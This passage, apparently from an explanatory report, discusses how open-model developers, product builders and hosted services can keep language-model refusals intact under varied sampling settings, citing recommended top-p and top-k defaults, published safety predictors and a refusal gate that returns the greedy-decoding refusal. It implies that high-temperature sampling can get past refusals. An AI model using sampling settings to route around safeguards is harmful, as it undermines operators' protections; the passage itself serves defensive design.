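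Developers of open models can still influence people who never change the settings, because many models come with a recommended configuration. Howard and colleagues list top-p at 0.8 with top-k at 20 for Qwen2.5, top-p at 0.95 with top-k at 64 for the Gemma 4 models, and top-p at 0.9 alone for Llama 3.1. Developers could choose these defaults with refusals in mind as well as text quality. They could also publish a safety predictor alongside the weights. Einbinder and colleagues ask for this because training a predictor for each model is one of the main obstacles to using their method.

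A business that builds a product on an open model has more control over the model's output, because its customers interact only with the product. The business can fix the temperature, truncate the token distribution before applying the temperature, and add a filter or a refusal gate.

A company that runs its own model as a hosted service has the same control. The model's weights and internal states stay on its machines, and it decides which settings customers may change. It could reject requests for a high temperature, but this would deprive customers of the variety they want for stories or brainstorming. With a refusal gate, the company could accept the high temperature and still return the model's refusal when greedy decoding produces one.
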